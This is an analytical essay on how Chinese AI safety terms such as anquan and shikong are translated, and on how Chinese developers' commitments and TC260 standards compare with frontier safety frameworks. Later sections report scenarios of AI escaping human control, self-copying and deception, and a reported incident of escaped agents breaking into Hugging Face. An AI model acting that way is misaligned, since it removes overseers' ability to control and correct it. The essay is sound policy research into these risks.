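# Translating Chinese AI safety terms and finding developers' safety documents

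## The documents and the people who translate them

Chinese regulators and AI companies use the phrase *anquan pinggu* (安全评估) for the checks that an AI system undergoes before or after release. Translators render it as "safety assessment" or "security assessment". An English reader would take the first as a company's promise to check whether its model could hurt people, and the second as a promise to check whether an attacker could get into it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a recommendation for "establishing an AI safety assessment system" from a Chinese policy document of that year. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report of September 2026, lists "security assessments" among the ways China oversees developers. Someone who reads only English cannot tell whether the two phrases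 translate the same Chinese term.

Anyone who compares the safety policies of Chinese AI developers with those of US companies faces this difficulty and a second one. The phrase can appear in a single company's promise, a pledge signed by many companies, or a technical standard. These documents have different issuers, and only some are binding. Anyone comparing them therefore has to identify what kind of document each one is before interpreting its wording.

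### Frontier safety frameworks and the Chinese texts

On the US side, people usually compare frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Typically, the company names the dangers it watches for (such as help with building a biological weapon), describes its tests, sets thresholds, and commits to certain steps if a model crosses one.

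The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. PYMNTS reported that the signatories pledged to publish safety frameworks for assessing risks and to avoid models whose risks they could not adequately mitigate. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign at the summit, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). By the spring of 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* counted three Chinese signatories. These pledges were voluntary, but California has since made publication a legal requirement for the largest frontier developers, effective January 2026.

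Researchers compare several kinds of Chinese text with these frameworks. The closest match is a company's own policy, such as the risk policy that DeepSeek issued in December 2026. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, published a similar document in July 2025, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with the research group Concordia AI. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing risks from frontier systems. The issuer can rewrite such a policy and, unless a law gives it more force, can choose how far to follow it.

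Model reports are the technical papers that a developer releases with a model, and they mostly record tests the developer has already run. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, counts them among the few sources on incidents inside Chinese laboratories, many of which withhold the details of their internal safety tests. A report can show that a company tested one model for some danger, but it does not oblige the company to test the next one. Anyone coding documents (assigning each passage to a category or score) who treats a report as a policy therefore credits the company with a promise it did not make.

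Technical committees write China's national standards, and the Standardization Administration of China, a state agency, approves them. The most important committee for AI safety is TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Companies must follow mandatory standards, while recommended standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them.

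These standards overlap with frontier safety frameworks to varying degrees. China's first national standards on AI security, finalized in 2025, dealt with current harms more than with emerging frontier risks, according to issue 21 of Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China. A planned mandatory standard for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, comes closer. The Standardization Administration formally ordered work on it in July 2026. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a national research centre for industrial control security, gives the standard's Chinese title as 智能体应用安全基本要求 and its plan number as 20263116-Q-252. The number is useful for following the project, but the standard will bind developers only once it is finished.

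TC260's secretariat also issues practice guides, which rank below the standards. In September 2025 it published one on classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, as a later issue of AI Safety in China reported. In TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft on the use of AI applications, the secretariat calls these guides "standards-related technical documents" (标准相关技术文件) that offer guidance on putting standards into practice. The bodies listed as drafting that guide include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. So when a company's policy and a TC260 guide share a phrase, the company did not necessarily borrow it from the state, because its own staff may have helped to write the guide.

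Two other texts need a longer description because comparisons so often rely on them: the commitments that Chinese companies signed together in December 2024 and TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework.

### The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), launched by the AI Industry Alliance, an association of Chinese AI companies and institutes. The alliance's secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which does policy research for the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Concordia AI names DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek among the signatories. Tencent also appears as a signatory in the entry for the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive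 of AI policy documents.

The signatories made six pledges:

- to give resources to dedicated safety teams;
- to test models rigorously, including by red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers;
- to strengthen the protection of data;
- to make AI software and hardware infrastructure more secure;
- to be more transparent and allow outside oversight;
- to advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and for embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other physical machines.

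Signatories face no penalty for breaking the commitments. CAICT did ask them to send details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for safety evaluation. It also encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk, with the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks as reference points. Concordia AI takes this as a sign of serious intent, and it may be right, but sending information to CAICT doesn't make it public, and researchers outside China may never see it.

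Singer finds the wording of these pledges sometimes identical to that of the Seoul commitments, and thinks Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text. Concordia also sees similarities, in transparency and foundational safety research, but notes that the Seoul signatories put more weight on defining critical risk thresholds. For a comparison with frontier safety frameworks, that difference matters more than the shared wording, because a threshold turns a general intention to manage risk into a commitment that an outsider could check. A Chinese company can honour all six pledges without stating the point at which it would hold a model back. Signing in Seoul did not guarantee a published framework either. In late 2025 AI Frontiers judged compliance patchy worldwide and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

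CAICT and its partners restated the commitments on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The new text is titled 中国人工智能安全承诺框架 in Chinese and "China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework" in English. It came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reproduces the full text in both languages.

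The word "framework" in that title can mislead, because the restated text is a list of seven short commitments. The seventh, on international cooperation, is new, and CAICT and its partners also added language on preventing the misuse of AI in frontier fields. Under the first commitment, each company sets its own "realistic" risk baselines and takes appropriate measures when it releases a model openly. The signatories do not commit to stopping training or withholding a model. CAICT said it would work with them to implement the commitments through disclosure, testing and verification.

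The two lists of signatories also differ. AI Frontiers points out that DeepSeek signed in 2024 but was absent from the second round, so the statement "DeepSeek has signed China's AI safety commitments" is true only of the first text.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework describes AI risks and measures against them. It covers AI activity across the whole country, from training data to public use, and is not a company's own policy. TC260 has released a version every September since 2024.

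The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) reached many readers through SESEC, a European project that posts a standardisation expert to China. SESEC noted in its reprint that TC260 had supplied the English. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* records a bilingual release of the second version, and Sheehan and Singer name CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, as a joint issuer.

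新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) is the state news agency's copy of a notice in which the Cyberspace Administration confirmed the third version. The regulator's website hosts TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) as one file, with the Chinese first and the English starting on page 49.

| Version | Release | Issuer | Main content or additions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Risks inherent in AI and risks from its application | TC260; SESEC |
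| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | TC260 and CNCERT-CC | Wider social risks such as job losses; five risk levels; guidelines for each stage of a system's life | SESEC; Sheehan and Singer |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Fuller treatment of agents and embodied AI; an appendix on managing the risks of agents | 新华网; TC260 |

None of the three is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, which is also non-binding guidance. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 "is not mandatory" but "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may follow when they manage the risks of AI products. The editor's note above that interview credits the framework to "the Chinese government", but the title page bears only TC260's name. A reader who relies on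 the note could easily mistake a standards committee's guidance for a government order.

Guidance of this kind can still quickly turn into rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 circulated a draft plan of 24 current and future standards to put it into effect, and by October 2025 some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. Geopolitechs' newsletter article on version 2.0, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes these yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without passing new binding law. That interpretation fits 2025 better than 2026, when the state ordered the mandatory standard on agents and its main planning agency promised to speed up work on an AI law.

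Version 3.0 is also relevant to the phrase *anquan pinggu*. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft Version 3.0, described a three-part assessment system: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out reviews and spot checks. His remarks appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state radio's website. In English, "passed an assessment" can therefore refer to a company's judgment of its own product or to an inspector's, however the translator renders *anquan*.

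### Who translates, and three kinds of translation

An official translation is an English text issued by the body that wrote the Chinese document, such as TC260's English versions of its framework or an English policy on a developer's own website. Because the issuer stands behind the wording, an official translation is the best evidence of how that body wants foreigners to read the document. Its terms can still be inconsistent. In the contents list of version 3.0, two headings use the Chinese word *yansheng* (衍生) for the same class of risks, but TC260's English has "secondary" in the first and "derivative" in the second, so a reader without Chinese might look for two classes.

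An independent translation is made by human translators at an outside body, such as a university centre or a research group. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translates Chinese policy documents, and its Emerging Technology Observatory runs the AGORA archive. AGORA also holds copies of English texts that others produced. Its page for TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* has the label "unofficial copy" and a warning that footnotes and tables may be missing. "Unofficial" here describes the copy and doesn't indicate who translated the text.

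Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, translates and summarises Chinese documents in its newsletter and in an annual report on the state of AI safety in China. Its *AI Safety in China* lists a brief on version 3.0 dated nine days after the release. Concordia also co-wrote Shanghai AI Lab's framework, so its choice of English terms is partly a choice about how to present its own work. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where Sheehan and Singer work, quote Chinese policy in English while interpreting it. Newsletters such as Geopolitechs and Colville's AI Under Heaven do the same on a smaller scale. Much of this output is summary. For example, Concordia's list of the six pledges conveys what the companies agreed to do, but it is not a reliable source for coding the signatories' choice of words.

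A machine translation is produced by software, including language models, and not revised by a human translator. If an issuing body publishes English produced this way as its own text, that text counts as official because the body has adopted the wording. In other cases, it can be hard to tell how the English was produced. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* opens with a stray line, "ChatGPT said:", above a summary of the document. That line is the only sign that software was involved. The page also uses "Security" in the framework's name, where TC260's English uses "Safety". Readers can't tell from the page whether ChatGPT worked from the Chinese or from somebody else's English, or whether ChatGPT or an editor chose "Security".

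## One Chinese word for safety and security

Engineers who work on aircraft, railways and medical devices treat safety and security as separate properties of a system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply these engineers' methods to AI developers' safety frameworks. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Not All anquan Is the Same*, summarizes their distinction by the direction of harm: safety concerns harm the system does to its environment, and security concerns harm the environment does to the system. A programming error that makes a drug pump give the wrong dose is a safety problem, while a flaw that lets a stranger log in to the pump is a security problem.

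The security problem can cause the safety problem, since the stranger may change the dose. Zhao, who works on cyber science at Wuhan University, points out that safety and security can each undermine the other. A cyberattack can disable a train's brakes, and an emergency maintenance password, added for safety, gives intruders another way in. Engineers still treat safety and security separately because the work differs. A safety team lists hazards and faults, then assesses how likely and severe the harm would be. A security team faces an opponent who adapts, so it studies what that opponent wants, who has access and where the software is weak.

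Chinese technical writing uses *anquan* for both safety and security, so "AI safety" and "AI security" both become 人工智能安全. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Chinese usually renders both names as 人工智能安全研究所, so a Chinese reader would not notice the change. SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* gives the official reason for the new name, a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and fraud. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement made ten days after the change, stresses national security and protection from crime. The institute has not entirely dropped the word "safety" in English, as it still lists a joint statement with Germany from June 2026 on "advanced AI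 safety and security".

The weapons risks that interest the institute are also hard to classify using the engineers' distinction. If someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, the harm runs outwards from the system, which suggests safety, but it starts with a hostile person, which suggests security. Zhao lists "foreseeable misuse" among the sources of safety risk and "misuse" among the sources of security risk. Frontier safety frameworks deal largely with this kind of case, so some of the confusion would remain even if Chinese had two words.

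### What *anquan* covers in Chinese governance

Officials use the word more widely than engineers do, usually in compounds. *Wangluo anquan* (网络安全) is network security or cybersecurity, and *shuju anquan* (数据安全) is data security. China has a law named after each. English readers have little trouble with these two terms because English also calls both security.

*Neirong anquan* (内容安全), content security, is harder to translate. It concerns whether the text, images or video that a service carries or generates follow the rules on permitted content. A chatbot that accurately answers a question on a forbidden subject has not malfunctioned, and nobody has attacked it. By the test of direction, the answer falls under safety because regulators see it as something the system does to society, but few English readers would expect "safety" to cover it.

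*Anquan* alone can also mean national security, for which the full term is *guojia anquan* (国家安全). *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of state-linked Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the US and UK institutes, cites Sheehan on a Communist Party phrase about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan says the party has historically used the phrase mainly to refer to national security and sovereign control over AI, and much less to refer to technical safety.

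TC260 used the word in a related sense in a technical document it released in February 2024. The document tells AI providers to assess the "supply chain security" of their chips and software, with a focus on "supply continuity and stability". A foreign export ban would threaten that kind of security without any accident or break-in.

### Two English titles for one standard

That document is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which covers training data, model outputs and the running of services offered to the public. This English title is CSET's; the Chinese drafters had supplied their own, "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET says in a translator's note that it changed "security" to "safety" because the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, which it calls safety, and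 not deliberate abuse or sabotage, which it calls security.

The document later became a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). CSET published its translation in May 2026 with the same note. The full Chinese title now contains *anquan* twice, because it begins with 网络安全技术 ("cybersecurity technology"), and CSET translates the word once as "security" and once as "safety". The introduction also names two companion standards whose Chinese titles both end in *anquan guifan* (安全规范). CSET translates this phrase as "Safety Specifications" in one title and "Security Specifications" in the other.

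CSET's reason fits only part of the text. The rules on accurate and reliable output deal with unforeseen problems, but providers must also guard against deliberate abuse by looking for backdoors, watching for injection attacks and refusing users who are plainly trying to draw out illegal content. The list of 31 risks at the back opens with incitement to subvert state power, which is neither an accident nor sabotage of the model. The drafters' "security" misleads in a different way, because readers may expect a document about hackers when a great deal of it is about the content of training data.

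Anyone citing the standard should use the drafters' English title with the Chinese beside it, and give CSET's title when quoting CSET's text. The word "security" in the official title is not evidence that TC260 distinguishes safety from security. Seven months after publishing the "security requirements", TC260 called its next major document the AI *Safety* Governance Framework. The China AI Safety and Development Association also uses "Safety" in its English name.

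### Zhao's proposal for a second word

In a proposal dated May 2026, Zhao argues that computer scientists and engineers should remove the ambiguity in the Chinese itself by keeping *anquan* for safety and writing *anbao* (安保) for security. *Anbao* already refers to protective arrangements, such as the joint "security" mechanism that the Chinese embassy in Peru set up with the Peruvian police. Some of the argument's premises are much stronger than others.

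Zhao begins by claiming that safety and security are different properties, and the evidence for this is good. Each has its own family of standards, with its own methods and kinds of proof. For instance, IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electronic systems, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security management. Misuse is the exception, as the weapons case shows, and it is a large one for AI policy.

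Zhao's next premise is that a shared word does damage even when everybody knows the difference. Chinese researchers can explain in context which sense they mean, but they have to do so each time, and the explanation rarely appears in titles, keywords, database fields or review checklists. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have covered every identified hazard. An attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and changes a threshold in the car's perception system. If the review documents use *anquan* for every problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for a threat model. The mechanism is believable, and searching Chinese documents for "AI security" alone runs into the same ambiguity. But the car is an invented case, and Zhao doesn't cite an actual review that went wrong for this reason, so the size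 of the damage is unknown.

Zhao then argues that security, rather than safety, should get a different word. Chinese standards already use 功能安全 for functional safety and 预期功能安全 for the safety of a system's intended function, so it would be hard to change the word for safety. This is the weakest step in the argument because, as Zhao admits, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law establish *anquan* just as firmly for security. A better reason to change the word for security is that it has no general term of its own. Chinese has terms for "information security" and "cybersecurity", but writers use *anquan* for the broader category that also includes physical protection, supply chains and stolen model weights.

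Zhao prefers *anbao* to other candidates. *Anfang* (安防) suggests burglar alarms and video cameras, and *baomixing* (保密性) covers only confidentiality. *Anbao* combines easily with other words and is close enough to *anquan* for readers to guess its meaning. These are sensible reasons to try the term, and Zhao proposes only a trial, in which writers would keep official names when citing laws and standards and add *anbao* in their own analysis.

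Zhao answers three objections and considers the strongest to be that established usage cannot be changed. Zhao replies that new papers, textbooks and glossaries can start using both terms side by side, and that replacing the old word becomes more urgent as it becomes more entrenched in forms and databases. This shows that academic writing can change, but it offers little to people who compare company policies, because companies write for regulators, who will keep using the words in the law.

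Another objection is that *anbao* does not sound like computing. Zhao points to "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud", which were all borrowed from outside computing. This answers the objection, because people get used to such words.

The last objection is that safety and security are too entangled to be worth separating. Zhao answers that causes, symptoms and treatments are also entangled, yet doctors still need a name for each. This is convincing for engineering, since nobody can study how a break-in leads to an accident without telling the two apart. It works less well for governance, because Zhao's glossary has no entry for content security, and a two-word scheme would have to put political and moral rules about output into one of two categories that engineers designed for other things.

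If a Chinese author adopts the convention, *anbao* means security and *anquan* on its own means safety. In all other texts *anquan* is ambiguous, so a translator first has to find out whether the author has adopted the convention.

### Counting *anquan* in policy texts

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied the word statistically by mapping which terms occur near each other in official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025. They name the Global AI Governance Initiative as an example of the Chinese texts but do not list them all. Their subject is securitisation, the process by which political actors present something as a threat that calls for exceptional measures.

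Their software split the Chinese text into words with the help of a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms, then moved a window of 15 words along each document and recorded which terms shared it. To separate real associations from chance, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of windows that contain term $x$, and $P(x,y)$ is the share that contain both $x$ and $y$. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the two terms appear together more often than chance would predict.

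*Anquan* occurs 196 times in the Chinese texts. The term for artificial intelligence occurs more often, 371 times, but *anquan* has the highest degree centrality (0.286), which means it is linked directly to more terms than any other. It is most closely associated with "stability" (0.242), followed by "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225). Guo and Zhang conclude that *anquan* is a "super-node" that connects technical matters to political goals, and that in practice it means maintaining social order.

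Their appendix gives reasons for caution. The English word "safety" has the same degree centrality, 0.286, in both the EU and the US networks, and ranks lower there only because other terms score higher. *Anquan* also does little to connect other terms. The usual measure of this is betweenness, which records how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others. *Anquan* scores 0.051, against 0.298 for "R&D" and 0.286 for "algorithm". Its eigenvector centrality, which is high when a term's neighbours are themselves well connected, is only 0.014. The method may also have made *anquan* look more central, because Guo and Zhang kept links to certain protected terms, including "safety", that the statistical filter would otherwise have removed.

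The link to "stability" is real but modest compared with the link between "safety" and "health" in the EU texts, which reaches 0.517. Two words can also appear together often without meaning the same thing, as "safety" and "health" do in those texts.

Guo and Zhang usually translate *anquan* as "safety and security", or a variant of it, in the main text, but as "safety" alone in the appendix that lists the Chinese terms. A reader who looks only at the appendix would take 196 as the number of times Chinese policy mentions AI safety, although the paper is about how states turn AI into a matter of security. The totals don't show how many of the 196 mentions refer to accidents, hackers, content or the state.

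### One phrase, three scores

The phrase *anquan pinggu* (安全评估), the "safety assessment" or "security assessment" of the opening section, shows how this ambiguity affects a comparison. A hypothetical company's policy might contain one relevant sentence: 模型上线前须通过安全评估，合格率不达标的不得上线. In English, each model must pass an *anquan pinggu* before it goes online, and a model whose pass rate falls short may not be released.

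A researcher scoring policies on four yes-or-no questions typical of frontier safety frameworks might read the phrase as a check that outputs comply with content rules, a test of defences against intruders, or a dangerous-capability evaluation. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could give serious help with something like a biological weapon.

| Question | Content-compliance check | Cybersecurity test | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
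|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company test for severe dangers before release? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Does it test its defences against attackers? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it use a threshold for severe risk? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Does it promise to hold back a model that fails on severe risk? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **0** | **1** | **3** |

The same sentence can score zero, one or three points, depending on how the researcher reads it. Most of the difference comes from the last two questions, because a researcher who has decided that the test is about weapons will also read the pass rate as a risk threshold and the ban on release as a promise to withhold a dangerous model.

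TC260's 2024 document shows which reading is most likely for a chatbot offered to the Chinese public. Providers need an assessment report when they file their service with the authorities, and they may do the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it. The assessor checks at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96% of them must be free of the 31 listed risks. The assessor also asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

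The required assessment is mostly a content check, but it also covers cybersecurity rules on code audits, malicious input and the supply chain. A researcher who could see the company's report might therefore fairly award one point. Three would be wrong, because the assessment covers chapters 5 to 8 of the 2024 document. The passage urging caution about AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and about the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, is in chapter 4.

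The pass rate is a poor substitute for a risk threshold. A question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. A risk with 50 questions makes up 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could fail all 50 and still reach 90% overall. A frontier framework sets a separate limit for each severe danger because good results in other areas cannot offset that danger.

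Translation makes the mistake more likely, because neither English rendering suggests the content check that the company most probably carried out.

### Deciding from context

A reader can usually narrow down the meaning by asking what is being protected, where the harm is expected to come from, and which agency or institution is involved. The imaginary company's sentence contains no direct answer to these questions, but it uses "pass rate" (合格率), a term from the generative AI standard, which makes content the more likely meaning.

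| Likely sense | Protected object | Source of harm | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content security | Public order, state authority, users' rights | What the model generates | Filing a service with the Cyberspace Administration |
| Network and data security | Servers, model weights, personal data | Intruders, leaks, flawed code | Cybersecurity standards |
| National security | The state, supplies of key technology | Foreign powers, subversion, dependence on imports | Party and state strategy documents |
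| Safety from severe risks | The public at large | Dangerous capabilities, misuse, loss of control | Research on advanced models, sections on frontier risk |

The agency is the least reliable clue. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the Cyberspace Administration as both the country's main online censor and the body most likely to block a dangerous model, because companies need its review before they launch. Its involvement therefore fits both the first and last rows of the table. TC260 has "cybersecurity" in its name but has written documents that belong in every row.

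Test suites are also a problem, because developers may report one overall score for a mixture of things. FlagEval, a model-testing platform run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has a category called "Safety and values". It covers whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP", helps with cyberattacks or reveals private information. A model that is politically careful but careless about malware could still get a good combined score. Unless the developer publishes the separate results, readers can't tell how the model did on either.

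The questions can't be answered for short slogans. A promise to "ensure AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable" specifies neither what is protected nor the source of harm. The researcher should leave the Chinese term in the data, mark the sense as unspecified, and report the company's score as a range. For the imaginary company, that would be 0 to 3, or 0 to 1 once the pass rate is taken as evidence. A range looks untidy in a ranking, but a single number would depend on how the translator read the term.

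### Political control and severe risks

Researchers disagree about whether one of these senses dominates. Alex Colville argued in a 2025 article for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, that "AI safety" in China puts political control first. He was responding to a growing view that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging. Sheehan had found that official use of the term was widening to include existential risk, Singer had seen a "strong similarity" between Chinese and Western company pledges, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us".

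Colville's main evidence is the generative AI standard. Violations of "core socialist values" come first in its list of risks, and in a set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, advocating human rights is classed as a possible threat to state power. By his count, ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 commitments contributed to the standard, and he infers that "safety" in their pledge means what it means there. He also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's named none and gave stock statements about government policy, while Alibaba's named some and added official messages.

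The standard partly supports him. Only 8 of its 31 risks come under core socialist values, and those include terrorism and pornography, which Western companies also restrict. Another 9 cover discrimination, and the other 14 cover issues such as copyright, privacy and unreliable answers. But the standard does give the core socialist values group extra attention, requiring providers to have at least 200 filter keywords for each risk in it, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination and no minimum for the rest.

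However, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* collects a good deal of evidence that Chinese institutions worry about severe risks. Shanghai AI Lab built SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. CAICT has discussed humans losing control of AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted a meeting of Chinese and foreign scientists on "catastrophic or even existential risks". TC260's first governance framework also covers dangerous weapons and loss of control.

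Almost all of this is research, discussion or voluntary guidance. When TC260 began turning its 2024 document into a national standard, the first draft left out the passage on deception, self-copying and weapons, and the requirements of the final 2025 standard also omit it. So Colville is largely right about the assessments that companies have to pass before launching a chatbot, and a researcher should assume these concern content control unless the text shows otherwise.

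He goes too far when he extends this to what Chinese companies and scientists mean by AI safety in general. The standard is mostly about content because it is aimed at services that can shape public opinion. Companies that helped write it may use *anquan* in that sense when they file a chatbot and in another when they test whether a model can help with weapons, just as an American company can have both a content policy and a frontier framework. Three chatbots' answers about Uyghur programmes show that political control affects the products, but they don't show what else the developers test. The mandatory standard for agents that the state ordered in July 2026 should be a better test of his claim, because an agent can do serious damage without producing any forbidden text.

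## What "loss of control" translates

English-language writers on AI safety mostly use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system. The usual Chinese counterpart, *shikong* (失控), is an everyday word that can also describe a skidding car, an unruly crowd or a fit of temper. Chinese officials use it for several AI problems, including one in which the AI does exactly what its user asks.

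Li Qiang (2025) tried to define the term in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*. Li directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, and wrote the entry for a glossary group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which published it in Chinese and English in December 2025. According to the Chinese text, no definition of *shikong* for AI exists in Chinese literature. In the English text, this becomes no "established" definition. The English is more accurate, because Li later quotes a 2025 white paper that defines a form of *shikong* for AI agents.

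Li treats *shikong* as the opposite of control. Drawing on a 2024 work on command and control technology, Li says control requires that the controller be able to assess a thing clearly and accurately and to correct its course. On this view, *shikong* has two dimensions: the system stops working according to set rules or human wishes, and people lose the ability to operate and manage it.

The proposed definition joins these with "or", so either condition is enough. An AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with the goals people intended, or if people are "unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention over its operation". A chatbot that invents a court case counts because it has departed from its intended goal, even though the user can close the window. A trading program that earns money as planned, but too fast for anyone to stop it, also counts. The definition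 therefore includes a large share of ordinary software faults. If Li had written "and", it would cover only systems that do something unintended and that nobody can stop, which is much closer to what frontier safety frameworks are about.

English usage isn't settled either. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, compared definitions from AI research with those used in aviation, the nuclear industry and cybersecurity, then proposed three grades called deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The invented court case would presumably count as a deviation at most. Grades would also suit Li's closing diagram, which relates risk to the level of control, from "absolute control" to "loss of control", although Li's written definition has no such scale.

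### The comparison with armed groups

Li also borrows two tests of control from international law, which courts use to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports. The International Court of Justice applied "effective control" in 1986 to US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal put forward "overall control" in 1999.

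In Li's summary, a state has overall control of an armed group if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also organizes, coordinates or plans its military actions. Effective control concerns particular acts and requires proof that the state directly ordered them. Li suggests that both tests could apply to AI by analogy, with "the AI system" substituted for the armed group.

The analogy is weak because the courts were asking who was responsible for an act, whereas people who worry about AI want to know whether anyone could stop an AI. A state that orders a massacre has effective control over it, even if its fighters would have ignored an order to turn back. But a developer has lost control of an agent that would ignore an order to stop, whatever instructions the developer gave it earlier.

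The tests also give odd results when applied literally. An agent chooses many of its own steps. If a user asks it to book a flight and it picks the airline, nobody ordered that choice, so the user would lack effective control over the booking, even though they could cancel it with one click. The overall control test is too easy to meet, since almost every developer finances, trains and equips its models and plans what they are for. In the Reuters report carried by The Standard, "escaped OpenAI agents" broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had built those agents, equipped them and set them to work, which would meet much of the test for overall control.

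The consequences are also a problem. A state that lacks the required control over a group is not responsible on that ground for the group's acts, but few people would want to excuse a developer because its agent acted without a direct order.

Still, the distinction between control over a system's general operation and control over a particular act is worth keeping. A company may set an agent's purpose, permissions and budget but have no way to halt a single payment. Anyone comparing policies can ask about both kinds of control without using the legal tests, which Li offers only for reference.

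### Four uses of *shikong*

Chinese texts on AI use *shikong* and related phrases in at least four ways.

| Use | Typical Chinese wording | What is out of control | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI escapes human control | 脱离人类控制 | An AI system | The system, acting against human wishes |
| An agent departs from its set behaviour | 行为失控 | An agent's conduct | A fault or drift in the agent |
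| Weapons knowledge slips out of existing controls | 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 | Knowledge that states try to restrict | Extremists and terrorists |
| A situation gets out of hand | 失控, often alone | AI development in general | No particular system or person |

The escape scenario is the one English readers expect. In version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 describes an AI that makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. The Chinese heading is 脱离人类控制, "breaking away from human control". The word *shikong* does not appear in the heading or in the passage below it.

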